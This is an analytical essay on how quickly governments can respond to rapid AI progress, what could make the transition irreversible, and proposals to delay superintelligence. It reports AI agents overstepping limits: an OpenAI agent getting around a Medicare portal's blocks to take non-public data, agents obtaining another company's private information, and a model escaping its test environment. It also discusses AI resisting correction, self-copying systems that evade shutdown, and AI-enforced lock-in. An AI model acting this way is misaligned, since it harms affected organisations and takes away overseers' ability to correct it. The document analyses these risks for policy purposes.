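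Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted humanity to surrender its free will. In his reply, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared government by AI to autocracy, whose supporters have always promised faster and better decisions. He thought a society should refuse that bargain even if the promise were true. He also distinguished AI that governs from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug.

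His earlier remarks are harder to fit into that distinction. The Straits Times reports that in late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order humans around, and that in February 2026 he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Predicting that AI will lead doesn't mean he endorsed it, and the life-critical cases he meant may still be single tasks. Amodei in turn accused some unnamed chief executives of repeating that AI should be just a tool without doing anything different in their own products.

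All three men publicly reject handing government to AI, so the dispute is narrower than it sounded. Kulveit and colleagues, however, are concerned about handing over individual tasks, which these statements don't address. A ministry could let AI assess benefit claims, then draft the rules for them, then estimate what each rule would cost, each time for a good reason. No one would have proposed handing over government, but the minister would be choosing among options that AI had written, using evidence that AI had prepared.

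## How quickly governments and other institutions respond

Before a government can change how AI is used, it has to notice a problem, decide what to do, put the decision into force and make people comply. In June 2026 the US government did all of this within four days of the release of two AI models. The EU's main rules on high-risk AI will apply more than six and a half years after they were proposed.

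In the table, "noticing" is the time from the event or first warning until someone who could act knew about it, and "deciding" is the time from then until the formal decision. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement.

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Putting into force | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, main high-risk rules | 14 months, from white paper to proposal | 3 years 1 month | 3 years 6 months | From December 2027 |
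| EU postponement of those rules | 7 months after a missed deadline for standards | 7 months | 4 weeks | Nothing to enforce |
| California's SB 53 | No clear start | 9 months | 3 months | Since January 2026 |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No clear start | 13 years, to a decision to draft rules | No rules yet | No rules yet |
| AI agent's breach of a Medicare portal | 12 weeks | 2 weeks, to a public response | New law possible in 2027 | Investigation under existing powers |
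| US export controls on Anthropic's models | 2 days after release | 1 day | The same evening | Immediate, lifted after 18 days |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 years | 2 years 4 months | 15 months | Rich countries ended most CFC production by 1996 |
| UK lockdown, 2020 | 1 month | 7 weeks | 3 days | Immediate |

### The EU AI Act and the American state laws

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. EU governments agreed their position in December 2022, the European Parliament agreed its own in June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal that December, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). Most of that time went on each side working out its own position, and bargaining between them took only about six months. ChatGPT came out six days before the governments agreed their position. The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models like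 the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them along the way.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its obligations begin in stages. The rules for high-risk AI, which cover areas such as education, migration and critical infrastructure, were due to apply from August 2026. Companies needed technical standards to show that they complied. The Commission requested these in May 2023 with a deadline of April 30, 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025), but the standards bodies missed it. An IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most* called the August 2026 date practically impossible to meet.

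The EU therefore postponed the rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that lawmakers fast-tracked the change because companies and regulators might not be ready. It went from proposal to legal force in eight months, compared with 39 for the original Act. According to Cooley, it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline. So the EU can legislate fairly quickly when the change is simple and everybody faces the same date. Agreeing on a delay was also much easier than agreeing on what the rules should require. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the delay mainly gave Brussels more time and left the Act's excessive demands in place.

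American states have moved faster with narrower laws. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, but only from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

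How quickly California acted depends on the starting date. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The state took 23 months from that bill's introduction to bring a weaker law into force.

The state laws also give regulators little information about AI research inside companies. Chan and colleagues point out that current reporting rules either cover companies' internal use of AI for research poorly or don't specify what to measure. A company might not have to report a sudden speedup in its research.

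### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2013 the members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval, and talks began in Geneva the next year. The members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. More than 120 countries support negotiating a treaty, but India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly blocked proposals to start, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

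On November 21, 2026, countries at UN talks on killer robots agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. It leaves open whether the result will be binding. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador said in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

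The thirteen-year delay is mostly due to disagreement among governments, so faster drafting or more meetings would have done little to shorten it. A majority vote could have started negotiations long ago, but a treaty without the main military powers would leave out many of the most advanced weapons.

### The breach that nobody in government noticed

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The portal had blocked some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks. It retrieved non-public data and read internal program files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

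Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays at both OpenAI and the Australian government. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

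That makes 92 days. For up to 54 of them, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. For another 29 it knew but told nobody in the Australian government, and the last nine passed inside the government. A 72-hour reporting deadline counted from August 12 would have saved 26 days. It would not have shortened the first 54, and an incident that injured nobody might not have counted as serious enough to report.

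Once ministers knew, they set up a taskforce and announced the breach within days. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called its impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, so the case is weak evidence of how Australia would handle a serious attack. It is better evidence about detection, because the government's systems missed the intrusion and it found out only because the company responsible investigated and reported itself.

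In *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo argued that governments should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. That would save years of legislating. But such criminal laws usually require that someone intended the intrusion, and OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend.

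### Three fast responses

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive called the Trump administration about a way around the model's safeguards, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

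The department needed no new law. According to Lawfare, it most likely relied on powers from 2018 that let it impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Egan (2026) notes in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that it already used such letters regularly for chips. It also had to deal with only one company, and the models ran on computers that Anthropic could control. If Anthropic had published the models for anyone to download, the department could not have used a letter to recall the copies.

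The order was fast partly because it skipped checks. No other agencies formally reviewed it, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that the law didn't require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). The Harvard Law Review points out that one of the two provisions the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by particular countries, although the order covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the demonstration the company reviewed found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the order stopped a real danger or was a hasty mistake.

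The same government was much slower to produce general rules. An executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary testing framework by August 1, but the administration still hadn't published one by mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) warns that when events move faster than rulemaking, each emergency order becomes a precedent, and the precedents can add up to a system of rules that nobody designed.

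The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, is a common example of quick international action, but it came 13 years after chemists first warned of the danger in 1974. The talks on autonomous weapons have taken as long. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments signed the treaty 28 months later. They already had a framework convention to build on, agreed two months before the report, and a small number of companies made most of the chemicals. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had not relied on the hole, because nobody had yet proved what caused it. The hole surely added to public pressure, but it may have mattered less than people remember.

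During the 2020 pandemic, governments imposed some of the fastest restrictions on daily life in peacetime. Britain confirmed its first cases on January 31, and the prime minister announced a lockdown on March 23. Three days later, the health secretary made it law through regulations under a 1984 public health act, before Parliament had voted on them. Even this was too slow for a disease whose cases were doubling every three or four days. In June, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the number of deaths.

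In all three cases the people in charge had legal powers or a treaty framework ready, few parties needed to agree or comply, and they could see the danger. An intelligence explosion would involve only a few companies, and the US government has shown that it can make one of them withdraw a model within hours. But the danger might be hard to see, because the acceleration would begin inside a company and could look from outside like a series of successful products. The Medicare breach suggests that even a direct attack on a government's own computers can go unnoticed for months.

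### Institutions that had to change pace

The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries support, began as an annual summary of the evidence for policymakers. Nine months after the first edition, its leaders published an interim update. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. In 2025, for example, the longest time horizon among AI models rose from about 40 minutes in January to more than two hours in August.

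At METR's more recent estimate, time horizons grow almost sevenfold between annual editions and about 2.6-fold between half-yearly ones. More frequent updates keep policymakers better informed but don't speed up any of the steps that follow.

On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where many scientists post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Even a quick rule change may not solve the problem. A cap like this restrains people who post many papers, but does nothing if AI allows many more people to post one or two each.

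### How much progress happens while a law is being made

During the five years it might take to make a law, AI normally advances by five years of progress. At twice the old pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, it would advance by what used to take ten years, and at ten times the old pace by what used to take fifty. For the EU's main high-risk rules, with a timeline of six years and seven months, the figures would be about 13 and 66 years. The order against Anthropic came three days after the models were released, so even at ten times the old pace, AI would have advanced by only about a month of progress in that time.

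In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the pace of progress takes 17 months to rise to tenfold, and those months bring about 3.4 years of progress at today's pace. If the pace then stayed at tenfold, about 39 years of progress would occur while a law begun at the start took five years to finish, compared with 50 if the pace had jumped to tenfold immediately. Most of the mismatch would come after the first 17 months, so a law finished by then would lag far less than one that took five years.

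If detection takes 11 of the 17 months, as it would for Li and colleagues' ideal observer, the remaining six months are enough for an export order or a lockdown, but not for a law that takes as long to pass as SB 53 did.

These figures measure progress in AI models, while laws mostly deal with what the models do. If hospitals take ten years to adopt a new system, regulators have much of that time to write rules for it, however fast the models improve. In other areas the effects are immediate, as when an agent breaks into a website. Chan and colleagues expect that attacks and defences in cybersecurity could both speed up and perhaps keep pace with each other. Biology is more worrying, because a virus spreads by itself. If defence depends on manufacturing a vaccine and giving it to each person, faster research helps the attacker more.

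### Rules set in advance

Institutions don't have to match the pace of AI if they decide beforehand what to do. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% in a day. This rule, first adopted in an earlier form after the 1987 crash, stopped trading four times in March 2020 without anyone having to hold a meeting. The Montreal Protocol allows slower adjustments. Its members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and a two-thirds majority is enough if they fail to reach consensus. The change then binds every member without a new treaty.

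Chan and colleagues recommend this approach for an intelligence explosion. Since progress would outpace normal policymaking, they want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in. For example, a company might have to show that it can monitor its automated research before continuing it, or keep increases in its models' abilities below a set limit for a given period. Data centres could prepare ways to pause particular research workloads.

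A trigger needs a number that people trust. Anyone can see a share index fall, but most of the data on an AI company's research is visible only to the company. METR's estimate for Anthropic could be well below or well above twofold depending on one assumption, so a rule that took effect at twice the old pace would have led to a dispute over whether the company had reached it. Governments could reduce this problem by fixing the measure in advance and giving independent auditors access to the data.

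Triggers also go out of date. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a company can train an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the computation and stay below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but someone first has to notice that it needs changing.

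Advance plans also fail when the emergency isn't the one expected. Britain's official inquiry into Covid-19 concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans focused on influenza. The 1984 act was more useful because it gave ministers broad powers and left the details until later. But broad powers are easier to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed controls to slow down every company except one it favours.

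The Atlantic Council suggests a compromise for emergency orders against widely used models. The government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. This would keep most of the speed of the June order. But because the harm would have to be under way already, the power could be useless against a danger that officials can only forecast.

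Governments can also use AI to speed up their own work. Software could have read OpenAI's email to Services Australia within seconds and alerted someone, even in the middle of the night. The gains would be smaller in legislation, where people need time to argue and reach agreement. If drafting and analysis took up half of the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force, and AI had done all of that work instantly, the Act would still have taken more than 19 months, enough time for 16 years of progress at ten times the old pace.

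Institutions that use AI to keep up also hand it more decisions, especially when officials have only hours to respond to a crisis. Writing rules in advance avoids some of this shift, because people can debate the rules at their own speed and use a machine only to trigger them.

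## What would make the transition irreversible

A government that reacts slowly can still correct its mistakes later, unless something irreversible has happened in the meantime. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each one is. Four are reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and the refusal of rival states to accept inspections. Six are difficult to reverse, including society's dependence on AI and the spread of chips to places that nobody tracks. The other five, which Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse, all involve knowledge or software: better algorithms, new kinds of AI, and the creation or release of dangerous models. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting AI development. The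 pattern is still plausible, because people can't erase a widely known method the way they can repeal a law or dismantle a factory.

### The spread of models and falling computing needs

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. The weights of a top open model take up about a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Once a developer publishes them, it can't withdraw the model, ban users or see what they do with it, and users can remove its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing models with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

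The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In tests of hacking ability, AISI found that two open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026 and four months for general ability in May. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions and four to six months on public ones, so public tests may understate the gap. If a closed model that can automate AI research appeared at the end of 2027 and the gap stayed about the same, anyone could probably download a similar model before the end of 2028.

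That delay could grow. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Developers could also stop publishing their best models, or governments could forbid them to. In August, however, the US government's voluntary reviews did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

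Published weights matter so much because running a model is far easier than training it. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. But even if nobody published anything, better algorithms and data would gradually let smaller groups train powerful models themselves.

If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year, training to that level takes 243 times less computation after five years (3^5) and about 59,000 times less after ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that several older estimates are close to this rate. Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% range from two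 to 50, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about twentyfold.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32 times less | 1,000 times less |
| 3-fold | 243 times less | 59,000 times less |
| 6-fold | 7,800 times less | 60 million times less |
| 10-fold | 100,000 times less | 10 billion times less |
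| 20-fold | 3.2 million times less | 10 trillion times less |

The largest of these numbers can't be right. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 calculations. A phone could do one ten-billionth of that in a couple of hours. High rates must therefore slow down at some point, but they could matter even if they didn't last long. A single machine with eight AI chips of the 2020 generation does roughly 10^15 useful calculations a second, so it would have needed about 2,100 years to train GPT-5. If the computation needed fell threefold a year, by 2032 the same machine could train an equally able model within a year. It could do so by the end of 2028 if the fall were tenfold a year, and by 2036 if it were twofold. Training a model that took ten times as much computation as GPT-5 would become possible about two years later at the threefold rate, and one year later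 at the tenfold rate.

Small groups probably gain less than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help far more in large training runs than in small ones. In the experiments, a modern design needed 6.3 times less computation than an older one in tiny runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times bigger. The figure of more than 20,000 for the largest runs is an extrapolation far beyond the experiments. Ho also thinks that much of the progress comes from better data, some of it written by stronger models. A small group can copy abilities that way with few resources, but only after someone else has trained the stronger model. If both points are right, stopping the largest training runs would also slow everyone who learns from them.

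It is technically impossible to recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Governments could still stop anyone from training more powerful models as long as training them takes large numbers of chips. This would be much harder if the downloaded model could do AI research, because it might keep reducing the number of chips required.

### Dependence

Dependence becomes hard to reverse when organisations lose the people and equipment they would need to work without AI. This can happen even with a technology that nobody fears, such as the satellite navigation system GPS. Until 2010 the US Coast Guard ran Loran-C, a network of radio towers that ships and aircraft used to find their position. GPS was more accurate, so the government switched Loran-C off, expecting to save $190 million over five years.

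By then telephone networks, power grids and banks also used GPS to synchronise their clocks. The research institute RTI International estimated in 2019 that losing GPS would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day. At that rate, a five-hour outage would cost more than the government had expected to save in five years. Congress ordered a land-based backup for the timing signal in 2018, but by 2025 nobody had built it.

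Some of the losses were easier to repair. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then resumed in 2015 because of worries about cyberattacks. South Korea, whose GPS signals North Korea has repeatedly jammed, kept and upgraded its radio towers. Countries can therefore limit their dependence, but they seem more willing to pay for a backup after seeing the main system fail.

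The same thing could happen with AI in an office that stops hiring. Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 caseworkers, gives new cases to AI, and loses a tenth of its remaining staff every year. It has 590 left after five years and about 350 after ten. With enough money it could rebuild the workforce in a few years, but it couldn't switch the AI off next week. As dependence grows, a sudden shutdown therefore becomes impossible long before a planned withdrawal does.

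Few organisations are near this point, since most companies report that AI hasn't changed how many people they employ. Programmers may be the furthest along, because METR could no longer find enough willing to work without AI.

Dependence on AI mainly supports the claim that stopping would mean giving up too much. It is a better argument against switching off existing systems than against halting work on new ones. Barnett points out that governments could ban further large training runs and let people keep using the models they already have, as long as those models aren't dangerous. But investors have put enormous sums into data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and they would lose money from a halt even if existing systems kept running. People who expect AI to produce medical breakthroughs, or who have grown attached to an AI companion, might also oppose a halt.

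### Concentrated power

Even powerful rulers need other people to carry out their orders. A coup by hardliners in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce how much human support someone needs to seize or keep power.

They also think that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everybody else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. A company with secret access to a much better model might use it to persuade its regulators. Fear of this could lead rivals to threaten or attack the leader before it got too far ahead.

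Today, leading AI companies are often only a few months ahead of their rivals. Without an intelligence explosion, a four-month lead probably wouldn't let anyone dominate the world. But if AI sped up its own development tenfold inside one company, that company could make as much progress in four months as it previously would have in 40, before a rival's own acceleration began. The practical advantage would be smaller, because rivals could copy some of that progress and new weapons would take time to build.

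Limiting the spread of models can make this danger worse. If two companies keep their best models secret, terrorists can't download them, but neither can anyone who might want to resist the companies or the governments that control them. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power, and that better defences could make relations between states more stable.

Courts, legislatures, rival states and a company's own employees can all reduce a lead in AI before it becomes decisive. After that, the shift to AI decision-making would be politically impossible to stop unless those then in power chose to stop it.

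### AI that resists correction

An AI system that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it if people switch the system off or give it a different goal. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have a reason to prevent both, even if its goal had nothing to do with survival. This would cause an irreversible loss of control only if the system pursued its goals consistently, those goals conflicted with what people want, and the system could defeat attempts to correct it. Developers might avoid the problem by training AI to accept correction, but they don't yet have a reliable way to do this.

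AI agents have already acted outside their instructions. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents assigned to security tests went beyond their intended scope and obtained another company's private information. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal also began with an ordinary research task. These incidents show that the limits developers set can fail. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting aims of their own, since an agent may overstep its instructions simply by pursuing its assigned task too aggressively.

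People could also become worse at correcting AI. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A model with harmful goals might then influence the training of its successor.

The hardest case to reverse would be a dangerous system that could copy itself to new computers, pay for its own computing power and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers countermeasures as extreme as shutting down the global internet, and warns that even these might fail. He adds that some systems able to spread like this might do little harm. Chan and colleagues write that more capable systems might in future form persistent networks of such agents.

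Even with such a system, stopping AI would remain technically possible unless the system had spread to computers that people couldn't find or shut down, or could maintain its own power supply and equipment.

### Whether AI could make institutions permanent

A shift that people can't reverse for 20 years might still end later. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concerns a more extreme possibility, that AI could make an institution stable for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They call a feature of the future locked in at a particular date if people were very uncertain about its long-run fate before that date and much less uncertain afterwards. Their argument requires AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, but not superintelligence.

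Governments have fallen in the past for reasons that include invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technologies that changed people's values, and rebellion. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI officials wouldn't age, and a government that didn't need human soldiers couldn't fall by losing their support. Ageing may matter less than it seems, because one analysis found that the average dictator would last only four years longer without it.

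An institution would first have to preserve its goals. It could store them in an AI mind that understood them in detail and could judge situations the institution's founders had never imagined. Keeping several copies protects the stored data from errors. If each copy of a number has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping the copies on different continents also protects against fires and earthquakes.

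The institution would also need AI officials who kept pursuing those goals as they learned about the world. It could regularly reset them to a thoroughly tested earlier state and have less experienced copies supervise them. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and compare their answers. Finnveden and his co-authors think that making AI loyal enough for this is easier than the usual problem of making AI safe, because a dominant institution could ban competing systems and take as long as it liked.

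Finally, it would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. It could have an AI watch each person at all times. The authors estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent as much computing power as a human brain probably has. Watching eight billion people would therefore have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times world output. The price of computation has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. After one such decade, the surveillance would cost between 2% and slightly over 100% of 2022's world output. The authors think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

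"AGI and Lock-In" claims only that a lasting AI-run institution is feasible, and it assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set one up. It presents its arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption as solid, but its argument that AI officials would stay loyal as less certain.

The argument seems weakest in assuming that AI officials' values would stay fixed, because officials have to learn in order to govern, and learning can change what they value. The economist Robin Hanson expects that even simulated human minds would grow less flexible with experience and have to retire after a century or two. Restarting from an old copy avoids this, but the copy knows nothing about the present, and teaching it could change its values too. Proponents reply that a sufficiently cautious institution could ban troubling ideas or halt technological progress. That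 might work for a government with no rivals, but any other government would fall behind.

Copies also share the same flaws. Majority voting corrects random errors, but a hacker's trick that fools one official may fool all of them. The authors name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need. Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he discusses lock-in as one of that argument's weakest points and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

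The argument also provides little information about 2040. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, this will almost certainly happen eventually. At 1% a year, the chance is 63% over a century but only 13% by the end of 2040. However, an institution that was initially stable enough to last only a few decades could use that time to extend its stability. If this happened, by 2040 people might no longer be able to change course, even though no one had noticed a particular moment when the arrangement became permanent.

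### Chips, data centres and past restraint

The best reason to think people could still reverse course is that advanced AI depends on an unusually narrow supply chain. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the special memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. A few governments could therefore stop most new production. New computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, so 18 months after a halt, the world would have about a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

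A halt would not affect chips already in use. The largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. A halt also might not affect Huawei, which has a separate supply chain and made about 6% of AI chips that year. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, into China by the end of 2025, though the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. About 1.5% of that estimated total, or 10,000 H100s, could repeat GPT-5's training in about six months if they ran at 40% of their maximum speed. A government that tracked nearly all the world's chips could therefore still miss enough for such a training run.

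Large data centres are much easier to find. Some use as much electricity as a small city, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that tracks them using satellite images and building permits. But the first 13 large American sites in the database held only about 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered, so inspectors would have to visit many more. Only three of 86 sites tracked from open sources are in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which attributes this to a lack of verifiable information. Intelligence agencies can presumably see more. Smuggled chips would be harder for them to find, because 10,000 chips need only about 10 megawatts, a hundredth of the power used by the very largest sites.

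Governments have given up powerful technologies before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in less than four years, with each side inspecting the other. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. Governments have also taken decisions back from machines. Australia abandoned its Robodebt scheme and in 2020 agreed to refund about A$720 million. It could do this partly because it still had officials who could assess welfare claims.

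Restraint has failed when countries couldn't check on each other or faced a new threat. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation and went back to them after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

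These precedents apply better to chips than to models. Replacing a destroyed missile takes a factory, but a country that deletes a model may still have a copy on a hidden drive, and Barnett notes that nobody has found a way to prove otherwise. Governments can therefore prevent a dangerous model much more easily than they can get rid of one. As long as training such a model takes thousands of chips, it is technically possible to stop the training, and the main obstacle is getting rival governments to agree.

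## Deliberate delay and the proposal to hold superintelligence until 2040

Governments could deliberately delay superintelligence. The most detailed proposal for doing so is *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which had earlier published *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* recommends a policy called Plan A rather than predicting what will happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when companies would otherwise have built it.

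The 2030 date was the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Lawfare in August that he expected superintelligence sooner if nobody intervened. He ranks the American government's options by speed. Under Plan D, the companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, they give up a few months of their lead over China to work on safety. Plan B adds measures to slow China, from stricter export controls to sabotage. Plan A is a verified agreement with China to advance slowly, and Plan S is an agreement to shut down AI research.

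As of August, Kokotajlo gave Plan A an 18% chance and Plan D a 20% chance. He had lowered Plan D from 30% after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

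### Limits on chips and research

In the scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the winner makes a deal with China. Research that needs large amounts of computing power stops for about six months in 2029, according to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*. Development then resumes under joint limits in 2030.

The limits depend on controlling chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the method in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments order the few companies that design or make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. Inspectors find existing chips through sales records and data centres' electricity use. The authors estimate this would locate 98.5% of them. All these chips then go to licensed data centres that both countries can inspect.

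Both governments set the same ceiling on AI ability and raise it together. They also steer companies towards improving models with more chips instead of better algorithms, because nobody can take back a better algorithm. Around 2035, when AI matches top human experts in nearly every field, the governments stop raising the ceiling.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, also quotes a limit on the production of robots and computing power, which can grow at most fourfold a year. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots and chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The reviewer expects these limits to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would shrink China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many each country already had.

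### Openness, inspection and deterrence

Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train AI except the finished models' weights and some of the data. Research would take place in open data centres whose activity anyone could study. Separate data centres would serve customers. The connections between their chips would be too slow for efficient training, and most of what customers typed would stay unpublished.

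Openness is meant to reduce the reward for racing as well as expose cheating. Many researchers want AI to keep reasoning in text that people can read, but each company has a reason to explore faster, unreadable methods before a rival does. If every competitor could copy a new method immediately, the company that found it would gain much less.

Secret projects could also copy advances in algorithms. The authors guess that about 67% of this progress would leak under full openness, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites and couldn't leave. They still prefer openness because they think bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects.

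The plan limits the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second to protect the model weights. At this rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 12 days. Alexander says theft would take decades, but that is true only of models hundreds of times larger than today's best open ones. The limit would therefore also require checks on what leaves, which the plan includes by copying all outgoing data to a public database.

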